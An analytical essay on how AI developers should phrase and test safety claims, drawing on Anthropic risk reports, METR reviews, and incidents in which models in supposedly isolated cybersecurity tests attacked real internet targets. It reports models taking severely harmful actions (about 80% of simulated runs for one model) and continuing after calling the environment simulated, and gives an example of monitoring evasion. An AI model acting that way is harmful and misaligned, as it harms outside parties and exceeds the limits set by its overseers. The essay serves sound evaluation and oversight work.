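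The outside reviewers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage but found several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence also depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is relevant, but Anthropic didn't have it when deciding whether to release the model, and it can't rule out a catastrophe that is rare or takes longer to develop.

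METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the claim about research automation. This conclusion weakens the argument but does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic could respond by providing better evidence or by narrowing the claim from all domains to the few it has studied.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company deserves credit for raising the rating publicly, but without numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimate rose by a fifth or tenfold. The August assessment may also cover newer models, so the change doesn't by itself show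 that the February rating was wrong.

As with pumps and cars, the author needs sub-claims about precursors to harm. An invented example is "In the company's own use, model M tries to evade monitoring in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions." About 300,000 randomly chosen sessions without an attempt would support this claim at 95% confidence, if reviewers can recognise every attempt.

The claim about bias is the easiest to test, and the October study treats the list of ethnic insults as a counterexample. Anthropic could fairly reply that the sentence describes results on a benchmark that doesn't include a request for insults. On that reading, the list doesn't refute the claim, but the claim covers much less than many readers would assume. Adding "on this benchmark" after "outputs" would have prevented the dispute.

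### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers switch off some safeguards during cybersecurity tests to find out what a model can do. This is reasonable only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In four incidents that Anthropic has described, models could reach them because a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

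"The test environment is isolated from the internet" is a capability-limited claim that depends on an outside control. It is precise and relevant, and one successful connection would refute it. Engineers can check it by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment before each test. Telling the model that it has no internet access is not evidence that the environment is isolated.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute doesn't count against the assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Such tests need a different claim, about what prevents a connected model from harming outsiders.

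The search for incidents relied on a similar belief. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It later found more records with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had stated that Anthropic "found three incidents", which remains true, although "there were three incidents" would have been false.

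Anthropic did withdraw another claim. In July it said, based mainly on what the models had written in their reasoning, that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the tests, changing the evidence that the targets were real. If the belief explained the attacks, clearer signs of a real target should have made attacks less common. For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, such signs made little difference until they were unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

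Anthropic also built a simulated version of that incident to test newer models. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would stop on the real internet from one that would call the real internet a simulation and carry on. It supports a claim about behaviour in this simulation, but a claim that the newer models are safe to test without safeguards still depends on someone checking the network connection.
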